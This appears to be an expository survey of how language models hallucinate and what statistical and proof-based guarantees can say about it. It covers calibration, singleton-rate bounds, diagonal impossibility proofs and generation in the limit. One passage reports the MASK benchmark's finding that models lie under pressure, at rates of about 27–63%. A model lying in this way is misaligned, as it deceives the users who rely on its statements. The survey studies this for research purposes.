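# Probabilistic and proof-based approaches to hallucination in language models: what each can and cannot guarantee

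## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as a guarantee

A hallucination, in research on language models, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write fluently whether or not what they write is true. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, an example that opens their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are inventions. The real meanings of PGGB include the Production Guild of Great Britain and the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing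 many genomes at once that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues introduced in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). A careful assistant could have named either, asked which field the user had in mind, or admitted that it did not know.

Researchers have responded to this problem in two broad ways. Some try to lower or bound the rate of false statements with statistical methods, training, or documents supplied to the model. Others accept an answer only if it comes with a certificate, an object that lets a program check the answer without trusting the model. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "guarantee", partly because they differ on what counts as an error.

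### How a model writes

A language model produces text one word at a time. (Strictly, it works in tokens, which are often pieces of words, but nothing here hangs on the difference.) Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for each word that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

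p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. These probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text has no labels marking it true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). "Perfect" is a plausible next word after "PGGB stands for", and "Guard" is plausible after that. Later training and web search can change the probabilities a good deal, but the model still generates one word at a time, and no step in that process itself checks the finished sentence against the world. Calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the answers are right, is a separate matter.

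### Lies, repeated errors and unfaithful answers

A false statement from a chatbot might be a lie rather than a hallucination. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intent that the listener accept it. As a stand-in for a model's belief, they used the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. They first gave the model a prompt with a reason to mislead about some fact, such as a request for a press statement, and then asked it about the same fact three times without any pressure. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted the belief shown in the neutral answers. Lying rates for the ten models they list ranged from about 27% to 63%.

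Those models are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to current ones. The more durable finding is that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Teaching a model more facts should therefore reduce its hallucinations but may not make it lie less. The PGGB answers look like hallucinations by this test, since nobody had given the chatbots a motive to deceive.

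*Bixonimania* is a harder case because the chatbots that described it were passing on an error somebody else had planted. A researcher made up this skin condition to see whether chatbots would treat it as real, as Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

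Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would not count this as a hallucination. They judge a model against the information it had access to, so an answer that agrees with its training data is not a hallucination even when it is false. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The right answer at the time of asking was Paris, but the model made nothing up. Kalai and colleagues use a wider definition and treat falsehoods in the training data as one of several causes of hallucination. The wider definition is more useful for a patient with sore eyes, because the advice is equally wrong whatever the cause. The cause still matters for the remedy, because a model can in principle learn to hold back when it has no information, but in the bixonimania case it had false information.

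Unfaithfulness is disagreement with a text the user has supplied. Bang and colleagues imagine a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. The user asks where, *according to the document*, the games were held, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but contradicts the document. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats its mistakes. Bang and colleagues classify the Paris answer as a hallucination, which is consistent with how the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. But using one word for both failures invites confusion, so it is clearer to keep "hallucination" for falsehood about the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with a given text.

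*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) explains why specialists disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation may call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering may call it correct. Under the paper's definition, calling an answer a hallucination presupposes a reference that settles what is true, a view (the part of the reference the model gets to see), and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the answer is then marked true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The definition requires people to state which reference they used, but it does not settle which one they should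 use.

It is hard to define hallucination in a way that splits text cleanly into valid statements and errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Kees van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) on answers that contain several vague claims, but they avoid the problem by assuming that every plausible text is either valid or an error. That is reasonable for proving theorems, but texts are harder to classify in practice. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives examples from the automatic writing of reports, such as whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". One basketball summary said that the Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage, and readers disagreed about whether this was false because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Another summary named the Grizzlies' leading scorer and added that Isaiah Thomas had 15 points,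 which was correct, but Thomas played for the other team.

Reiter would count that last sentence as a hallucination, since it leaves most readers with a false belief. This view has considerable merit, but it makes the verdict depend on what readers infer, which is much harder to check than what the words state. The error rate also depends on whether we count claims or answers. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, about 18% of such answers contain at least one error. A developer could therefore correctly report an error rate of either 1% or 18% for the same system.

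### Abstention, soundness and completeness

Abstention means declining to answer, by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. If a model can abstain, its response can be right, wrong or a non-answer. Kalai and colleagues class an abstention as valid, which seems correct, because it makes no false claim about the world. Avoiding hallucination altogether is therefore easy, since a program can reply "I don't know" to everything, but such a program is useless.

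Computer scientists call a checker that passes or rejects answers *sound* if it never passes a false answer and *complete* if it passes every true one. (If the checker works on certificates, completeness requires that every true statement in its domain have a certificate it accepts.) A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that passes everything is complete, so neither property is worth much alone. Meyer warns in *Soundness and Completeness* that the words mean nothing until somebody decides which mistake to forbid. For example, an analyser might wrongly report that a piece of code can never run. If the tool only issues style warnings, this is a false alarm, which is a failure of completeness. If a compiler acts on the report and deletes the code, the same mistake is a failure of soundness. For a language model, the mistake to forbid is letting a false statement through. Blocking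 a true one is a different kind of mistake, though Meyer notes that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement about a system's errors that follows from stated assumptions. A test score alone is not a guarantee, because it only records how the system did on the questions tested. Drawing any conclusion about other questions requires an assumption about how those questions relate to the tested ones.

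A guarantee applies only to the statement it covers, which may not be what the user wanted to know. For example, a guarantee that every sentence in an answer has support in the document does not ensure that every sentence is true. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures. Readers cannot tell without knowing what reference the answers were checked against.

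A guarantee can apply to each answer or only to an average over many. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 are common and 100 obscure, and gets 50 wrong, all of them obscure. Its overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate on obscure questions is 50%. A model that answers a question correctly once may also get it wrong on the next try. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score, in December 2026, was 92.4%. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, but the score is still one figure for the whole exam, so a user can't tell from it which easy question a model will get wrong.

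A guarantee depends on its assumptions. A bound calculated from past questions typically requires future questions to be of the same kind. A guarantee that an answer is faithful to a document ensures the answer is true only if the document is true, and a checker's verdict is only as reliable as the checker. Some assumptions can be inspected, while others are taken largely on trust, so it is useful to ask who could discover that an assumption had failed, and when.

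*How many questions are left unanswered?* OpenAI compares two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The first model makes far fewer errors, largely because it often declines to answer. For every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong. Its error rate can therefore be correctly reported as either 26% of questions asked or 54% of answers given.

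### Four test questions

No method treats all questions alike, so it helps to carry a few fixed examples from one method to the next.

A little-known person's birthday is an arbitrary fact that no pattern predicts, so a model that has no record of it can only guess. *Why language models hallucinate*, the preprint behind OpenAI's article of the same name, gives an example using the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its authors. The researchers asked a leading open-source model for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

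*Is 8,051 composite, that is, a product of two smaller whole numbers?* Anyone with pencil and paper can answer this without consulting a record, because the answer follows from the number itself.

If a user asks a model whether an uploaded lease permits subletting, the evidence for the answer is that lease, and general knowledge about leases cannot replace it. The lease is written in ordinary legal language, so two careful readers may disagree over a clause or find that the lease does not address the question.

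*Does a given program sort every list?* No number of successful trials can settle this, because there are infinitely many lists. But the code determines what the program does with each one, so the question is more like the one about 8,051 than the one about the birthday. Finding the argument is the hard part. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no analyser can be both sound and complete for such questions across all programs, though a correct verdict on one program is still possible. Meyer similarly notes that no general method can decide whether a program ever stops, but that working tools give sound answers for very large classes of programs, particularly when the programmer supplies a hint.

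## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The example comes from a 1982 paper by Dawid. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the idea to text generation.

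Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, says each time that it is 70% sure, and gets 700 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has made 300 false statements. If it had got 800 right while still claiming 70%, it would have made fewer false statements but been worse calibrated. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

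The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*. Researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that claims 70% confidence on every answer and gets 80% right has an error of 10 percentage points.

### Text, stated confidence and the choice to answer

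Specialists use "calibrated" to describe at least three things a language model does, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

One kind of calibration concerns the text itself. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every passage, and it is calibrated if statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real writing. This compares the model with what people write, not with what is true. Calibration also depends on whether we measure it over words or meanings. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, an old kind that chose each word using only the previous two, were naturally calibrated word by word but produced mostly gibberish.

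Calibration can also refer to stated confidence, as when a model adds that it is 70% sure. Kalai and colleagues explain why this kind of calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration score. They give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. On its leaderboard in mid-2025, every model scored below 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%, which means they were usually very confident and usually wrong.

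Calibration can also apply to a model's choice to answer. If a user asks for an answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, a model calibrated in this sense answers the questions that exceed that threshold and abstains on the rest, without having to state a probability. The open-source model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, after being told to respond only if it knew, failed to abstain when it should have.

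A language model can be well calibrated and still state falsehoods. If nothing in the training data reveals a person's birthday, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. When it then picks a date, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

### The first bound

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem, presented in 2024. They made the conditions as favourable to the model as they could: the training text contains no falsehoods, the world does not change, each document states at most one fact, and nobody tries to mislead the model with a strange prompt. No rule predicts the facts in question. Their example is a post stating that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews said it was divine. "Sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna", but almost any sentence of this form that a model makes up will be false.

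With n documents in the training data, they proved that with 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. The last two terms are tiny when false statements far outnumber true ones and the training set is large. If half of the training posts about lunch state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should therefore make up about half of the lunches it describes.

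This version had no prompts and no explicit "I don't know" option, so one could object that the model never had a fair chance to abstain. The 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues adds both and reaches the result with a different argument.

### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

The new proof by Kalai and colleagues starts from a simpler task, judging whether a plausible statement is valid. They call this the "is it valid?" problem and prove that a model that would do badly at it must also generate many errors.

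Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, containing |V| and |E| texts respectively. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and p̂ the distribution of the model's output. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

To set the test, toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution p, and on tails, draw an error from E with every error equally likely. To make the language model take the test, look up the probability it gives to the text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, count the model as having called the text valid, and otherwise as having called it an error. The share of wrong verdicts is errᵢᵢᵥ. Theorem 1 is then

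err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the training distribution and some share of what the model writes, and δ is the difference between these shares.

The proof separately considers texts whose probability under the model is above and below 1/|E|. Above this threshold, the misclassified texts are errors that the model classifies as valid. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each with probability greater than 1/|E|. So in this region the model generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies them.

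Below the threshold, the wrong verdicts are valid texts rejected as errors. Half the test comes from the training distribution, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of training text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is the same to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be valid text from this region, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one here has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the results for the two regions gives the theorem.

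Suppose the training distribution consists of equally common statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, and a model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 364,000 possible errors and the threshold is 1/364,000. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the model rejects all of them, including the 200 that are right. Those 200 make up 10% of the test. The δ term is zero because the model writes about the 800 known people exactly as often as the training text does. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, and the true rate is 19.9%.

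### Why it matters how many facts appear once

In that example we assumed that the model had missed 200 birthdays. In practice nobody knows how many facts are missing from a training set, but the singleton rate can be used to estimate it.

The method, due to Alan Turing, uses a large sample from a population to estimate how likely the next draw is to be something not yet seen. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. This works because the next draw is in almost the same position as an item removed at random from the sample. The removed item is new to the rest only if it occurred once, so the chance that it is new equals the share of such items. According to the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, an estimate from a million draws is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure with 99% probability.

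Theorem 3 applies this to *arbitrary facts*. Each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. "I don't know" is also valid, and the training text may contain any amount of it. Write N for the number of training examples and sr for the singleton rate, here the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. Write |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to a prompt c. Then for any training method, with at least 99% probability,

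err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and ln is the natural logarithm.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5%. Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons and δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5%, and the model must state a false birthday in at least 18.0% of its responses. With a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12% and the bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms and describe this case as an error rate of at least 20%.

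A calibrated model need not do much worse than this. The second half of Theorem 3 describes a method that is perfectly calibrated and whose error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

or 20.1% in the case with 100 million examples. The method memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear only once. Its errors are all on prompts whose answers it has never seen. It would therefore be a misreading of the theorem to think that singletons are the facts a model gets wrong. They matter because a training set with many of them has probably missed many others.

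The proof of the lower bound treats the answers to unseen prompts as if they were chosen at random after training, which is valid because those answers have no influence on the training data. The model's expected accuracy in judging whether such answers are correct is therefore no better than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate is at least about half the share of missing facts. Theorem 1 doubles this bound, so the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about the full share of missing facts.

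Adding more "I don't know" to the training text is unlikely to fix the problem. The calibrated method in the theorem learns to abstain, but on an unseen prompt it abstains exactly as often as the training text does for that prompt. People write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know, which has little to do with which facts are missing from a particular model's training set.

### How far the premises hold

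Real training text contains falsehoods, as the bixonimania case shows, so the assumption of clean data is unrealistic. But it does not exaggerate the hallucination rate, because Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise that rate.

The assumption that facts follow no pattern is much more restrictive. Birthdays fit it well, but lunches fit it less well because some people eat the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model might hallucinate less if it learned such habits. Whether 8,051 is composite does not fit at all, because arithmetic determines the answer. They see no statistical reason for a model to get such questions wrong or to misreport a document it has been given, such as a lease. Models can make both kinds of mistake, but the singleton rate does not explain them.

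The bound does not seem to explain invented references. Academics advertise their papers on web pages, CVs and indexes, so most titles should appear many times in the training data and the bound should be close to zero. Yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the theorem. Because the theorem sets only a minimum, a low singleton rate does not guarantee that a model will get a type of fact right.

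The third premise is that δ is small. A good argument for this comes from pretraining, where developers adjust the model to reduce a loss, a score that rises as the model gives less probability to the real text. One possible adjustment is to multiply all the model's probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all its probabilities to add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If δ were not zero, this simple adjustment would therefore lower the loss, and training a flexible model for long enough should already have made it. Researchers can also check δ by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own samples above it.

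None of this applies once developers start training the model for something other than predicting text.

### Why a truthful model should be miscalibrated

This explains the remark in the *Nature* paper that aligned models, which are trained further to behave as their developers intend, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The remark concerns the calibration of text. For example, a model might repeat every birthday it has seen and say "I don't know" for the rest, even though its training text nearly always gave a date. If the singleton rate is 20%, this model's δ is about 20% because it abstains far more often than its training text does. The lower bound therefore drops to about zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

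Such a model could still be very well calibrated in the other two senses. It chooses well when to answer, and if asked how sure it was, it could truthfully report high confidence in the birthdays it gives. So truthfulness and reliable stated confidence do not conflict, though the earlier paper's title might suggest that they do.

Giving up calibration does not by itself make a model truthful, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the framework of Kalai and Vempala and define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, because the framework assumes that all the training data are true. They prove that innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and that more training data cannot by itself remove the problem as long as the model keeps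 innovating.

The result depends on the same strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so it doesn't describe a model that works out new facts by reasoning. It seems right for facts like birthdays, where a model has to repeat what it has seen or give no answer.

### Testing the link with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built training sets in which they could control the singleton rate. They trained their simplest models, bigram models that choose each word based only on the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

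Researchers can deliberately miscalibrate a model by repeating some of its training examples, which makes the model overconfident about a few facts without changing the underlying set of facts. In some cases, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate of bigram models.

The results for neural networks were more mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two small T5 models and two small GPT-2 models on made-up biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% when the singleton rate was about 28%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both the start and the end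 didn't help any of the models.

Kalai and colleagues cite Miao and Kearns's work as largely corroborating their theory. It supports the direction of the relationship, at least for small models and artificial data, but it doesn't test the exact bound. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of each effect varied a good deal between models, and they treated the formula as a guide. They acknowledge that repeating a few facts also has a drawback, because the model may start bringing up those facts everywhere.

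### What post-training does to calibration

Almost nobody uses a *base model*, one that has only been pretrained. Developers first put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and often uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards responses people or programs rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that the post-trained model was much less so. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the report's graphs of these two results as fitting their theory.

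Later experiments have found the same pattern more widely. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration at the level of meaning by asking a model the same question 50 times, grouping answers that meant the same thing ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

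The proposed explanation extends the argument about δ. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its loss, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. To make that shift, the model must in effect be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. This suggests that calibration should worsen when a model reasons at length before answering, and in mathematics it did. Base models that reasoned step by step became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others.

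Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, since imitation uses the same loss as pretraining. The version trained further on people's preferences between responses became significantly miscalibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It defines a model's confidence in an option as the probability the model gave that option.

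| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

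Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little. Stated confidence also got worse. When the models were asked for a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones.

The post-trained models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the models were asked. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had suggested it reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

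These figures mostly show overconfidence and are not evidence of the desirable miscalibration of a truthful model. That kind comes from abstaining more often than the training text does, which a multiple-choice exam with no "don't know" option doesn't allow. The same objection applies to the GPT-4 graphs, and Kalai and Vempala note that the exam measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

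Post-training can avoid this effect. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a second reward to the usual one for correct answers. During training, the model answers each question several times and earns the extra reward when a correct answer agrees with its other attempts or a wrong one disagrees with them. The aim is for a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday to give many different dates when asked repeatedly, so that users can see that its answers are guesses.

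## Whether hallucination is mathematically unavoidable

The singleton bound applies to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Other researchers claim to have proved that it is. Their theorems use different definitions of hallucination, some of which include answering "I don't know."

Hallucination is unavoidable in one trivial sense. Language models commonly give every string of text a positive probability, and as Kalai and Vempala note, any such model has some chance of producing a false statement. But that chance could be minute, and the software that picks each word can exclude words whose probability is below a cutoff.

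### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world in which a function f, which a computer program can calculate, gives the one correct output for every question. A model learns from questions paired with their correct outputs. By their definition, the model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one question.

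The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here is a small version with three models and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **I don't know** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

We first fill in each model's answers, then choose correct answers that differ from the entries on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model A answers yes to question 1, so we make the correct answer no. Model B answers yes to question 2, so we make that correct answer no as well. Model C answers "I don't know" to question 3, so we make the correct answer yes. Every model now differs from the correct answer on at least one question.

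The full proof does this with an infinite table that has a separate row for each model at each stage of its training, so the result holds however long a model is trained. The proof only requires that some program can list all the models. Xu and colleagues argue that this covers every current model, because they all run in polynomial time (the time they take grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). The argument also applies to any single computable model, since the list can contain just one.

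A second theorem shows that each model is wrong infinitely often. Its proof sets the correct answer to question n to differ from the answers of the first n models, which requires questions with more than two possible answers. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth then makes an error about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) gives this kind of reply. It also points out that a proof by Banerjee and colleagues, which starts from the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, is essentially a diagonal argument too.

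### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The proof starts with a list of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts each of them. When developers build a model, the truth already exists. For any one computable truth, some program gives every correct output, though that program isn't on the proof's list. So the theorem rules out a training method that would learn *every* computable truth from examples, which is a demanding standard.

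Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) similarly object in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that Xu and colleagues require the model to identify the true function exactly, which makes impossibility much easier to prove. For example, a model that has seen the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s cannot know the next digit if both continuations are allowed.

The force of the diagonal argument depends on the question. It is strong when a birthday is missing from the training data, because any date the model gives would be wrong in most of the possible worlds consistent with that data. But 8,051 is not prime in any possible world, so no one can construct a truth that contradicts a correct answer about it. Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. This step seems weak, because the truth constructed in the proof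 need not resemble anything people ask about.

A bigger problem is that the definition counts abstention as hallucination. Model C in the table answered two questions correctly and declined the third. It made no false statement, but it still counts as hallucinating because "I don't know" is not the correct output. The theorem therefore shows that no model answers every question correctly in every possible world, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

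Xu and colleagues discuss abstention later in the paper. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers a question outside its training data, there is some world in which that answer is wrong. This result is arguably better than the theorem because it applies to false statements in the ordinary sense and identifies which models are at risk, namely those that answer questions their evidence does not settle.

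They also accept that their theorem for single models does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a search engine or a database. They say the same of code interpreters and calculators, but this is less convincing because a model with a calculator is still a computable system, so we could give it a row in the table like any other.

### Generating true statements from examples

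Another line of work studies whether a program can learn to produce new true statements after seeing only true ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. It starts with a list, possibly infinite, of candidate languages. Each language is an infinite set of strings, which we can think of as a possible set of true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language as the truth and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, until every member has eventually appeared. After each example, the program must output a string it has not yet been shown. It can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it is never told whether its own outputs are true. The program wins if, from some point on, everything it outputs is true.

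In Mark Gold's 1967 version of this game, the program must name the true language, which is usually impossible. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can always generate from the true language, whatever the list.

Their example with arithmetic progressions shows how the tasks differ. Suppose the hidden set consists of evenly spaced whole numbers that go up forever and may also go down forever. Once a program has received 4 and 10, it can output 16, 22, 28 and so on without error, because the set must contain them. But it can never determine whether the numbers go down forever, since any finite set of examples has a lowest member.

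The general method is more subtle. An obvious strategy is to assume that the first candidate is the truth until an example contradicts it, then move to the next. This fails if an early candidate contains all of the truth plus some falsehoods, since no true example will ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program avoids the trap as follows:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that the examples contradict.
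2. Of those left, keep each one that is contained in every earlier survivor. These form a nested sequence, each inside the one before.
3. Output a new string from the last and smallest of them.

This works because the examples eventually eliminate every candidate that comes before the truth and lacks some true statement. From then on, all the remaining earlier candidates contain the truth, so the truth is part of the nested sequence. Every later candidate in the sequence is contained in the truth, so the program's outputs are true.

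This is a strong positive result, since the program never abstains and makes only finitely many errors, but it cannot detect when the errors have stopped. If the list of candidates is finite, some number of examples, fixed in advance, is always enough to end the errors. The program can also choose which true statement to make. An extension of the game adds prompts but requires only *some* valid continuation, which is not enough for a user who wants a particular person's birthday.

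### The cost in breadth

The program stays accurate by producing a narrower and narrower part of the truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether any program could avoid this, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting lists of candidates, no program can.

A generator has *breadth* if, given enough examples, it can produce every true statement it has not already seen. If it also has validity, the set of statements it can produce eventually matches the unseen part of the truth exactly. We could then identify the truth by comparing that set with each candidate. But identifying the truth is impossible for most lists of candidates, so no generator can have both validity and breadth for those lists.

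The proof requires a way to decide whether a generator can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any generator that writes one token at a time, including a language model connected to a code interpreter. They also report that Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list of candidates on which no generator of any kind succeeds.

Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a slightly weaker requirement, that a generator make no errors and miss only finitely many true statements. For lists where identification is impossible, no generator of the kind they study can meet even this requirement if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

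A program can eventually stop making errors if it is allowed to miss up to half of the truth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that achieves this for any list of candidates. Half is the best possible in the worst case, because the program is not allowed to repeat the examples it is given, and those can make up the other half.

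*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) partly supports accepting some hallucination in return for more breadth. It requires a generator to produce the more important statements in good time and finds that errors can then be made rare but not eliminated. But accepting hallucination does not always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues show that for some collections of candidates too large to put in a list, a program can avoid errors in the long run but covers a vanishing share of the truth, and no amount of hallucination increases that share.

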